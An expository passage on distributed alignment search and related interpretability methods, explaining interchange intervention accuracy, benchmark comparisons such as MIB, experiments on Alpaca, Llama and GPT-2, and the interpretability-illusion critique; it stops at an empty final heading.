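In the AND network, the right rotation follows from the weights. In a trained network nobody knows it beforehand, and trying groups of neurons one by one soon becomes impractical: there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32. DAS instead treats R as something to train:

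1. Choose a causal model, a variable in it, a site in the network (such as the residual stream at one layer and token position) and a subspace size k.
2. Sample a base and a source input, such as 17 + 25 and 30 + 47.
3. Run the causal model on the base with the variable set to its source value. For the carry, this gives 32.
4. Run the network on the base, replace the first k coordinates of the rotated activation at the site with the source's, and let the later layers compute as usual.
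5. Adjust R to make the predicted answer, 32, more probable. Leave all the network's own weights as they are.
6. After repeating steps 2 to 5 over many pairs, measure how often the swap gives the predicted answer on pairs that played no part in training.

The share of correct swaps changes in jumps as R changes, so gradient descent can't maximise it directly. Geiger and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy instead, which for a single correct answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives it:

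loss(R) = Σ −log P(causal model's answer after the swap | network after the swap), summed over pairs

A full rotation matrix for a vector of 512 numbers has 262,144 entries. Only the rows in V matter, so a two-dimensional subspace needs just 1,024 entries. The search can still end at a poor solution, and the starting values of R affect which solution it finds. Geiger and colleagues ran the search three times with different random seeds and reported the best result.

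### Reading an interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is defined as an average over every combination of base and source inputs, but experiments test only a sample of them and so estimate it. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) argues that researchers should report a confidence interval and state which inputs and interventions the average covers, because changing them changes the claim. For 1,000 independently sampled pairs, one of the bounds he uses puts the true IIA within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured value, with 95% confidence. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance and measures IIA on pairs that weren't used to train R.

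An IIA also needs a baseline, because a useless subspace can score 50% in a task with two equally common answers, and more if one answer is more common. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) estimate this baseline in *Interpretability at Scale* by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. For four causal models of the same yes-or-no task, the baseline ranged from about 50% to 60%.

Scores between the floor and 100% are hard to interpret. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons. Using DAS to look for the final answer at an early site, they got an IIA of about 78%. They then sorted inputs by which swaps worked, and found that swaps worked almost perfectly between inputs where "A and B" was false, for which the answer is C. A subspace that holds only C, rather than a noisy copy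 of the answer, would explain this well. In their data, A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, so such a subspace would score 81%.

Wu and colleagues hold that a score of 100% over all pairs justifies saying that the causal model correctly describes a causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. This claim applies only to the inputs tested and the chosen site. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only the causal model's final output, so two causal models that predict the same outputs after a swap get the same score even if their intermediate steps differ. The subspace may not be unique either. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can even work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that the usual DAS objective inflates the effects of learned subspaces.

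A low score doesn't prove that the variable is absent. The researcher may have picked the wrong site or too small a subspace, or the network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. If the causal model always gives the right answer, the network's mistakes on the task also lower the score. Mueller and colleagues therefore exclude from their benchmark the inputs that the network gets wrong.

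### The two original experiments

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to the shapes task from their work on causal abstraction, where the answer is "true" if both pairs of shapes match or neither does. This time they trained a three-layer network instead of designing one by hand. Each shape was a random vector, and the network reached 100% accuracy on vectors it had not seen in training. They then tested three causal models: one computes whether each pair matches, another computes this only for the left pair, and the last stores only the first shape and makes all comparisons in the final step.

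For the other experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments. The main causal model has one variable for whether the word in the first sentence implies the word that replaces it in the second, and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. They searched for these variables in the vector at the start of the input, which BERT's classifier uses to give its final answer.

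They compared each learned subspace with the nearest alignment to single neurons, which they obtained by matching each rotated axis to one neuron. The table gives the best IIA over all layers and subspace sizes they tried:

| Task | Variables | Learned subspace | Nearest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Both pairs' relations | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Shapes | Left pair's relation | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Shapes | First shape | 0.55 | 0.48 |
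| Sentences | Word relation and negation | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Sentences | Word relation | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Sentences | Identity of one word | 0.96 | 0.50 |

In the shapes network, the perfect score came from using 8 of the first layer's 16 dimensions for each relation. Using only two dimensions for each still gave an IIA of 0.97. In the second layer, the best score for the same variables fell to 0.67, probably because the network had already begun to combine the two relations into its answer.

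The results are good evidence that these variables don't line up with single neurons, but the comparison has weaknesses. The scores come from training pairs, although Geiger and colleagues also tracked accuracy on unseen pairs. Their separate brute-force search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, and on the shapes task it reached 0.60 for both relations, below the 0.73 in the table. A more thorough search over neurons might have scored higher than 0.73. The published brute-force scores for the sentence task match those for the shapes task in all nine cells, which suggests a copying error.

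A perfect score left one ambiguity, which Geiger and colleagues resolved by running DAS again inside the subspace it had found. A subspace that seems to hold "the first word implies the second" might store that relation as a single true-or-false value, or it might store both words, with later layers computing the relation. Swapping the whole subspace gives the same answer in both cases, because copying two words also copies the relation between them.

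The two possibilities differ when only part of the subspace changes. If the base words are "dog" and "animal" and the swap replaces "animal" with "poodle", the relation should change from "implies" to "doesn't imply". That can happen only if the subspace contains information about the words themselves. Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to find a word's identity in half of the subspace. The second rotation reached an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a data structure holding two word identities.

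The same test on the shapes network gave the opposite result. Searching for the first shape inside the subspace for "the left pair matches" produced an IIA of 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. The network had computed the relation, and the subspace no longer held that shape's identity in a form DAS could find.

DAS might also succeed in a large network by finding random directions that happen to work. To check this, Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, which perform the shapes task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there were many more random directions to search. A high IIA on training pairs is therefore weaker evidence in a large model than in a small one.

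### Choosing the size and the token position

DAS leaves its user with several choices, starting with the size of the subspace. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, trying every size would take 1,024 training runs. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS to learn the size together with the rotation. It gives every rotated coordinate i a weight m_i between 0 and 1:

m_i = sigmoid((i − b_start) / β) × sigmoid((b_end − i) / β)

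patched coordinate i = (1 − m_i) × base value + m_i × source value

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so coordinates between the two boundaries get weights near 1 and the rest get weights near 0. Training adjusts the boundaries and gradually lowers β, which sharpens the edges. With b_start = 0, b_end = 100 and β = 10, coordinate 90 gets a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 110 gets 0.27. With β = 1, these weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1. The method can use a continuous block of coordinates because R is learned at the same time and can rotate the variable's directions into that block.

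In successful runs, each variable took up only 5–10% of the vector, but Wu and colleagues had to train a separate rotation for every layer and token position they tested.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token position. It trains a second transformer, called a hypernetwork, whose outputs determine how to intervene in the model under study. The user supplies a base text, a source text and a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city". If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", the hypernetwork pairs the token "nna" with "Paris". It also computes a vector that defines a reflection, which turns a fixed set of orthogonal directions into a new set spanning the subspace for "country". Copying the values in that subspace from "Paris" to "nna" should make the model continue the base text with "France".

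Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that scores whether a swap changes the intended attribute, such as a city's country, and whether it leaves other attributes unchanged. Plain DAS trains only for the intended change, so nothing in its training penalizes a subspace that also carries the city's language. Multi-task DAS trains for both goals, but the user has to fix the token position. It averaged 76.0 on the benchmark, while HyperDAS averaged 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each entity type. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation, and the user still has to choose the layer.

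The hypernetwork's flexibility also gives it a new way to score well without finding the variable. A RAVEL swap should change the answer only if the base text is about the target attribute. If the hypernetwork could detect the base text's attribute, it could intervene only when that attribute matched the target. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the part of the base text that specifies the attribute. They also penalised the hypernetwork for copying one source token into many base tokens, and forced one-to-one token pairs during testing. These precautions rule out particular shortcuts, but a more powerful search still makes a high score weaker evidence that the subspace held the variable before the search began.

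### Choosing the layer, the pairs and the hypothesis

Researchers usually choose the layer by repeating the search at each one. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) instead trains subspaces in several adjacent layers together, so a swap in an early layer changes what the later swaps act on. This could capture a variable that no single layer holds completely, but it locates the variable less precisely.

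Choosing the training pairs takes as much care as choosing the site. If the carry always changes together with another digit, DAS can succeed by swapping that digit instead. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using pairs of four-digit sums that differ in the carry into one column but have the same carry out of it and the same preceding output digit. The predicted answer then differs from the original in exactly one digit. Even with such pairs, Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer for at most 12.5% of new sums.

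Most importantly, the user must supply the hypothesis. DAS needs a causal model that can compute the right answer for every swap, so it can't propose a variable nobody has thought of. Muratore and Mathis reduce this requirement. With their method, the user lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, and the method takes its training targets from the language model's own probabilities. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the list is the four option labels, and the rule is that the correct position in the source replaces the one in the base. If the source's correct option is fourth, the model should choose the fourth label in the base question, whatever letter that is.

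At one site in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this approach reached an IIA of 90.8% with randomly paired questions. Muratore and Mathis reached 91.4% when they trained on prepared pairs and correct answers. The user still has to name the variable, and for some variables the approach saves little work. For the carry in 17 + 25, the list is the sums with and without the carry, 42 and 32, and the user has to do the addition to write it.

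## What learned subspaces have found in language models

In 2023, Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS, which learns the size of a subspace together with its directions, to test causal models inside Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. Later studies have found stranger variables in newer models, such as markers for the order in which a story introduces its characters. Each study used its own task, method of choosing the subspace and measure of success, so comparing their scores can't show whether a subspace is a better unit than a head or a single dimension. MIB, a benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, applies the same test to the different units.

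### Comparing a price with two bounds

Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca a lower bound, an upper bound and an amount in dollars, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount lay between the bounds. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. (They left out bounds less than $2.50 or more than $7.50 apart, where it made too many errors.) They wrote down four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly:

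- One variable records whether the amount is above the lower bound.
- Two variables record whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound.
- One variable holds the midpoint between the bounds, and the answer depends on how far the amount is from it.
- One variable holds both bounds, and the comparison with the amount happens only at the end.

These hypotheses can predict different results for the same pair of inputs. Suppose the base input has an amount of $3.50 and bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, so the answer is "yes", and the source input has an amount of $9.50 and bounds of $4.00 and $9.00. Both amounts are above their lower bounds, so copying the variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound should leave the answer at "yes". Copying a variable that holds both bounds should change it to "no", because $3.50 isn't between $4.00 and $9.00.

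The search covered the residual stream in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the amount's first digit to the end of the prompt. At the best sites, both causal models built on true-or-false comparisons reached an IIA of at least 0.85, as high as Alpaca's accuracy. The midpoint and both-bounds models peaked at about 0.72. The learned subspaces scored about 35 points higher than random rotations for the comparison models, but only about 12 points higher for the other two. Each variable took up 5–10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions.

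This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with the bounds before it forms an answer. It is weaker evidence that the account is complete, because a swap can only change the answer between "yes" and "no", and Wu and colleagues proposed all four candidate accounts themselves.

### Pointers in stories about beliefs

Alpaca's variables are true-or-false judgements. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for variables that work more like pointers in a computer program, which store the location of a value rather than the value itself. They wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she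 believes the bottle contains. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. Each test had 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly before any intervention.

In their causal model, every character, object and drink has an ordering ID, a marker for whether it came first or second in the story. The residual stream at the word "coffee" holds the markers for Carla, the cup and the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their markers reach the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match these copies with the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieve the drink's marker, "second". The model then uses "second" in the same way to retrieve the word "coffee".

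Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The model copies a piece of information to two places. One copy is an address, stored next to content that may be used later, and the other is a pointer, stored at the token where that content will be used. An attention head's QK matrix matches the pointer with the address, and its OV matrix moves the content to the pointer's token.

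To separate the marker from the word it leads to, they used a source story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token, a colon, from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the stream holds the retrieved word. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The causal model predicts this because the source's marker is "first" and the first drink in the original story is beer. Very few accounts of what the activations hold would predict "beer", whereas many are consistent with a swap that only transfers the source's answer.

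The pairing of the stories and the choice of layer separate the marker from the word, so they contribute more to this evidence than the subspace does. Prakash and colleagues found the subspace with a learned mask, which keeps some singular directions of the activations and discards the rest. Replacing only the part of the vector in this subspace had the same effect as replacing the whole vector, so a low-rank part is enough to produce the effect.

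Prakash and colleagues ran two further tests on the earlier steps. To find the markers stored with the drinks, they reversed the story's two sentences and copied the vector at each drink word to the same word in the original story. Although only the order of the sentences differed, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38. They also found the markers at the character and object words, at layers 20 to 34, but only when they held the vectors at the drink words fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer change together, so they still match and lead to the original answer.

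Some stories state that one character can observe the other, which requires another lookback. Prakash and colleagues found that replacing the vectors of that sentence at layers 10 to 23 with vectors from a story with the opposite statement changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the vectors of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. We would expect this if each replacement changed only the address or only the pointer, so that the two no longer matched. Because the stories had only two characters, the experiments couldn't determine exactly what the lookback retrieves.

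Prakash and colleagues also studied models with 14 and 405 billion parameters and a second set of stories, but the detailed evidence comes from short stories that follow a fixed template. The pointers resemble the position signal in the IOI circuit, which also directs attention using a name's position rather than the name itself.

### Names and numbers in small programs

Computer programs attach values to names explicitly, so a researcher knows every variable a model needs to track. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on 17-line programs. Each line except the last assigns a digit or an earlier variable to a letter, and the last line names the letter whose value the model must give. If the program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, then w is 2. The chain of assignments that leads to the answer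 has up to four steps, and the other lines are irrelevant. The trained model, which has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, answered more than 99.9% of unseen programs correctly.

Wu, Geiger and Millière suspected that the model keeps names and digits in separate subspaces of its 512-dimensional residual stream. They computed the principal components of the activations at the token to the right of the equals sign, which are the orthogonal directions along which those activations vary most. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the digit on that line and another to predict the variable's name, with a penalty that pushed each to use few components. The digit classifier used 10 of 256 components and the name classifier used 26. Replacing only the digit components had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and replacing only the name components did in 87.08%.

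A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. Unlike DAS, however, this search does not optimize for successful interventions, so the swaps independently test whether the model uses the information the classifiers found, which strengthens the result. The sizes of the subspaces are weaker evidence because, although they equal the number of digits and letters, they depend on the classifiers' penalty as well as on the model.

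The subspaces also describe only part of what the model does. Wu, Geiger and Millière chose them using programs whose answer isn't on the first line. When the answer is on the first line, the model's earliest layers often move the number straight to the end of the program. The model learned this shortcut early in training and kept it after learning to follow chains.

### The effect of examples in a prompt

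Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given twelve countries with their capitals and then a thirteenth country, a model will usually continue with its capital. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the residual stream carries this effect in Llama-3-8B.

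They used 34 factual relations, such as country and capital. For each question they prepared a clean prompt with twelve consistent examples and a corrupted one that broke the pattern, for instance by shuffling the answers. They then copied parts of the stream at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted one, at layer 30 of 32:

| Part replaced | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
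|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole vector | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The clean prompts gave 66.0%, so the full gap is 26 points. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues copied the subspace from a run on a different relation, and the model's prediction followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases. That rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% with one from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no intervention. They report a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and on a translation task.

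These controls rule out that any 73 dimensions would work, but it is less clear what the subspace holds. Tang and colleagues derived it from the covariance between the activations and the unembedding vectors of the correct answers, which are the directions that raise those answers' logits. A subspace chosen this way could hold the answer "Tokyo" rather than the task "give the capital". Replacing either would restore the right prediction, because the clean and corrupted prompts ask about the same country.

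Swapping the subspace between prompts about different countries would test whether it holds the task or the answer. For example, it could be copied from a source prompt about the capital of France into a base prompt about the language of Japan. The model should then answer "Tokyo" if the subspace holds the task and "Paris" if it holds the answer. "Paris" seems likelier because so few layers remain in which to look up a capital. A result from Tang and colleagues also supports this. In the middle of the network, replacing the whole vector starts to work before replacing the subspace does, so the task evidently affects the stream before these directions carry it.

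The other 4,023 dimensions sometimes contribute too. Tang and colleagues started from a prompt with no examples and added only the change that examples cause outside the subspace. Accuracy was 39% when the change came from one example and 58% when it came from twelve. With twelve examples, adding the change inside the subspace gave about 66%, and the full model reached 75%. They therefore describe the subspace as carrying most, but not all, of the effect.

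Copying a subspace between tasks can help distinguish an intermediate result from a final answer. On a 24-hour clock, seven hours after 20:00 is 3:00, but a model might first compute 27. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) copied a subspace from a Llama model's run on an hours task into its run on plain addition. In intermediate layers, this transferred the sum before it wraps around the clock, such as 27. In later layers, it transferred the final hour, such as 3. A similar swap from a weekdays task produced a strange offset of four, so the method does not always transfer a value exactly.

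### How MIB compares units

None of these studies establishes that a learned subspace beats simpler units, since that requires comparing them on the same model and task, with the same score. MIB's causal-variable track makes this comparison on five tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, school science questions from the ARC test, and RAVEL's questions about cities.

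For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base prompt has options A to D, with the fourth correct, and the source prompt has options P to S, with the second correct. Setting the position variable to its source value should make the model answer "B", and setting the answer variable to its source value should make it answer "Q". A method that mixes up the two variables will fail on one of them.

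Anyone who enters a method supplies a reversible map from an activation to a set of features, a choice of features for each variable, and the tokens at which to intervene. MIB then runs the swaps and computes the IIA. Mueller and colleagues entered five baselines:

- DAS learns new directions from the causal model's predictions.
- A learned mask selects from the raw dimensions of the vector.
- The same kind of mask selects from principal components.
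- The same kind of mask selects from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which learns its directions without knowing the variable.
- The whole vector serves as a control with nothing to learn.

The table gives the results for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages. Each entry shows the average over layers, with the result for the best layer in brackets.

| Unit | Position, multiple choice | Answer letter, multiple choice | Position, ARC | Carry | Country of a city |
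|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Raw dimensions | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS has the highest average in every column, but its lead varies widely. For the position of the correct option in multiple choice, its best layer is 18 points ahead of the raw dimensions. On ARC, its lead for the same kind of variable is only two points. The perfect scores for the answer letter mean little, because replacing the whole vector at the last token of the last layer necessarily transfers the source's output.

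In Qwen 2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, even replacing the whole vector scored 99% for the position variable at the best layer. At that layer and token, the position can evidently be replaced without also transferring the letter. Prakash and colleagues could move whole vectors between stories for the same reason. A subspace helps more in layers where both variables are present at once, which is why DAS's lead tends to be larger in the averages than at the best layer.

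Every method failed to find the carry. DAS seemed to find it at the last token in the middle layers of Llama when Mueller and colleagues used pairs of sums that differ only in the carry, but it had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in those pairs. On random pairs, the same search failed completely. In Gemma 2 2B, DAS scored 35% at the best layer, against 43% for the mask over raw dimensions, and Mueller and colleagues describe all the Gemma results as no better than chance. Despite these low scores, the models could still represent the carry in a form that no linear subspace captures.

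### Two signals in four heads

For IOI, MIB tests the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small instead of the residual stream. This makes it a direct comparison between whole components and subspaces within them. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment of Wang and colleagues on new sentences and fitted the margin of the correct name over the repeated one:

margin = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

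Each signal is again 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed. A method's score is the mean squared difference between this prediction and the model's actual margin after a swap, so lower is better.

| Unit | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace, 32 dimensions | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Raw dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The advantage over whole heads is larger for the name than for the position, where DAS performs about as well as a mask over the raw dimensions.

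The remaining errors are large in either case. The square root of 2.08 is about 1.44 logits, nearly as much as the 1.54 by which reversing the name should move the margin. Some of this error must come from differences between individual sentences, which the formula ignores, and no choice of subspace could remove that part.

The whole-head scores also show that the variables fit the heads only loosely. Head 7.9, supposedly a position head, matches the name on its own just as well as head 8.10, the supposed name head, with errors of 2.80 and 2.82 respectively. The usual division into three position heads and one name head is therefore one of several that fit about equally well.

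### Changing a city's country but not its language

In MIB's version of RAVEL, the attributes are a city's country, continent and language. If the base prompt is about which continent Paris is in and the source prompt is about Tokyo, copying the continent from the source should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", while copying the country should leave it unchanged.

Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the intervention targets, and half ask about another one. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 50%, or more if the two cities often share the attribute. Replacing the whole vector carries over every attribute, including those that should stay the same. For the country, this scored 47% on average in Llama and 53% at its best layer. DAS scored 58% and 64%, a modest success by comparison. It did better with the continent, at 75% and 83%.

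Half of the source texts are ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mention the city without asking for any attribute. These are harder because the method has to find the country in a general representation of the city and can't copy an answer the source run was about to output. In Gemma, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS generally scored lower with these sources than with questions, though it still found a signal at the city's last token in the middle layers. Using the whole vector never scored above about 50%.

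*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that one team's later entries raised the RAVEL scores considerably by extending DAS with non-linear functions. The simpler version passes the learned features through a function that squashes them to between −1 and 1, and the other version adds a small MLP during training. At the best layer in Llama, the simpler version raised the score for country from 64% to 79%, for language from 70% to 79% and for continent from 83% to 89%. The MLP version did about as well. The gains were small on multiple-choice questions, where the MLP version raised Llama's best score for position from 91% to 94%.

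### How much of the lead comes from supervision

Mueller and colleagues weren't surprised that DAS did best, because it is the only one of their baselines that learns its features from the causal model. The masks also learn from the causal model's predictions, but they can only choose among existing features, while DAS can learn new ones.

DAS also adjusts many more numbers than a mask over the raw dimensions does. For a 16-dimensional subspace of Llama's residual stream, the size that Mueller and colleagues set for the position and carry variables, DAS adjusts 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, while a mask adjusts 4,096. For RAVEL, where they gave DAS an eighth of the stream, it adjusts about 2.1 million. The test pairs are separate from the training pairs, so DAS can't have scored well by memorising the training pairs, but it had more ways to find a successful intervention.

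Mueller and colleagues' table supports the claim that directions off the standard axes help when they are fitted to the variable, as in DAS, but that changing axes doesn't help by itself. This is narrower than the conclusion they draw from DAS's lead, that such directions are generally better units than raw dimensions. Principal components are also off the axes, yet in Llama a mask over them has a lower average than a mask over raw dimensions in four of the five columns. Autoencoder features have a lower average in all five, though part of their deficit may come from the procedure, which leaves in place whatever part of the base activation the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

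DAS has the advantage of using few dimensions, which the scores don't reflect. Mueller and colleagues didn't penalise large masks, so a mask could select any number of raw dimensions, and a good score doesn't show that a variable sits in a few of them. DAS reached 91% for the position of the correct option with 16 dimensions out of 4,096, which locates the variable much more specifically.

High scores are harder to interpret when the method is more flexible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that a non-linear method may be expressive enough to compute the variable itself, and so succeed even if the model has no such variable. It calls for further controls. The carry results are weak evidence that the simpler of the two extensions does not do this. If that extension could compute missing variables, it should have beaten plain DAS on the carry too, but the best score in Llama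 was 65% for both.

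## When replacing a subspace works through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues argue that even a linear swap along a single direction can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the name and some of the evidence. The two sides agree on most of the algebra and disagree mainly about when we can say that a model uses a subspace.

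### A direction with two unrelated parts

A swap along a direction v adds (p_source − p_base) v to the base activation. It can change the output only if the source and base differ along v, since otherwise the bracket is zero, and if later computation responds to changes along v. A direction that the model uses to store and read a variable meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can also meet them by combining two parts that each meet only one:

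- The disconnected part differs between the two inputs, but it lies in the null space of everything that reads the activation.
- The dormant part would change the output if it moved, but it has nearly the same value on all normal inputs.

Swapping either the disconnected part or the dormant part alone does not change the model's output. When v is the sum of the two, the difference in the disconnected part makes the two activations differ greatly along v. The swap then moves the activation along all of v, including the dormant part.

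Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = x · (1, 0, 1) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

The network copies its input through unit 3. Unit 1 also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 has a large output weight but is always zero, so it is dormant. Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and swap from a source input x' into a base input x. The two dot products with v are x'/√2 and x/√2, so the swap adds (x' − x)/2 to each of the first two units:

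patched h = ((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2, x)

patched y = 2 × (x' − x)/2 + x = x'

The output is x', exactly as if we had replaced unit 3, although unit 3 still holds x. With x = 1 and x' = 5, the possible swaps give:

| Part replaced | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
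| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The last row suggests a way to detect the problem. The subspace spanned by units 1 and 2 contains the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, yet replacing both units has no effect. If the direction carried the variable on its own, we would expect a larger subspace containing it to carry the variable too.

Makelov and colleagues also show that if v lies at an angle α between the two parts, the movement along the dormant part is proportional to cos α × sin α. This movement is largest at 45 degrees, where v contains equal amounts of both parts.

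### Why MLP layers are prone to this

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small expands the 768 numbers it reads into 3,072 neuron activations, and its output matrix compresses them back to 768. The null space of that matrix therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the activation space. An activation can vary a great deal within this null space without affecting the rest of the model.

Suppose an early head writes a variable to the residual stream, a later head reads it, and an MLP layer between them plays no part. Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLP's activations will probably still contain both required parts. A dormant part exists because the MLP's output matrix has full rank. Some direction in the activations therefore writes to the stream direction that the later head reads, even if the MLP never writes there.

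A disconnected part exists because the MLP takes the stream as input, and the stream contains the variable. The layer's first matrix passes the variable to the neurons, so the variable only has to remain detectable in the null space after the nonlinear function. To test this, Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 ordinary texts and compared the geometry of the activations before the nonlinear function with their geometry in the null space afterwards. A linear fit explained about 80% or more of the variation in every layer except the first. They conclude that if a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs in the stream, one will usually separate them in the null space too.

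This argument does not depend on what the MLP has learned. If it is right, a search should find a working direction in almost any MLP layer between two communicating heads, though it would be surprising if all those layers took part in every such exchange.

### Two directions for the position of a name

The IOI circuit has the right structure for a test because the MLP in layer 8 comes between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP.

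Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third with new names, objects and places. The test pairs differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the repeated name. They measured success by the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

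logit difference = logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the swap) / (logit difference before the swap)

If a swap reduces the logit difference from 3.3 to 1.65, the FLDD is 50%. At 100% the two names are equally likely, above 100% the repeated name is more likely, and a negative value means the swap increased the difference in favor of the correct name. A second measure is how often the swap changed the model's choice to the repeated name.

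| Part replaced | FLDD | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the mixed direction in the small network. Removing the null-space part reduces its effect by more than two thirds, although that part can't affect anything by itself. The activations also separate by name order far more clearly along the null-space part than along the rest. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the 0.71 each of an equal mixture. The MLP's output hardly varies along the direction that guides the name movers' attention before the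 swap, but it varies strongly along that direction afterwards.

A single direction could be too narrow to capture how the MLP represents position, so Makelov and colleagues also learned a 100-dimensional subspace there. Replacing it gave an FLDD of 62% and changed 13% of choices. They then split each of the 100 directions into its null-space part and the remainder, and replaced the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. This larger subspace contains the original one, but replacing it gave an FLDD of only 17%. In the residual stream, the same procedure changed the FLDD little, from 190% to 200%.

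The most informative control used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the real one's. Makelov and colleagues left the real MLP in place and added only the change that a swap caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction in the random MLP that changed the logit difference even more than the one in the trained MLP. A random MLP has no learned information about names, so a successful swap in it depends on the layer's place in the network.

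### What the name movers read

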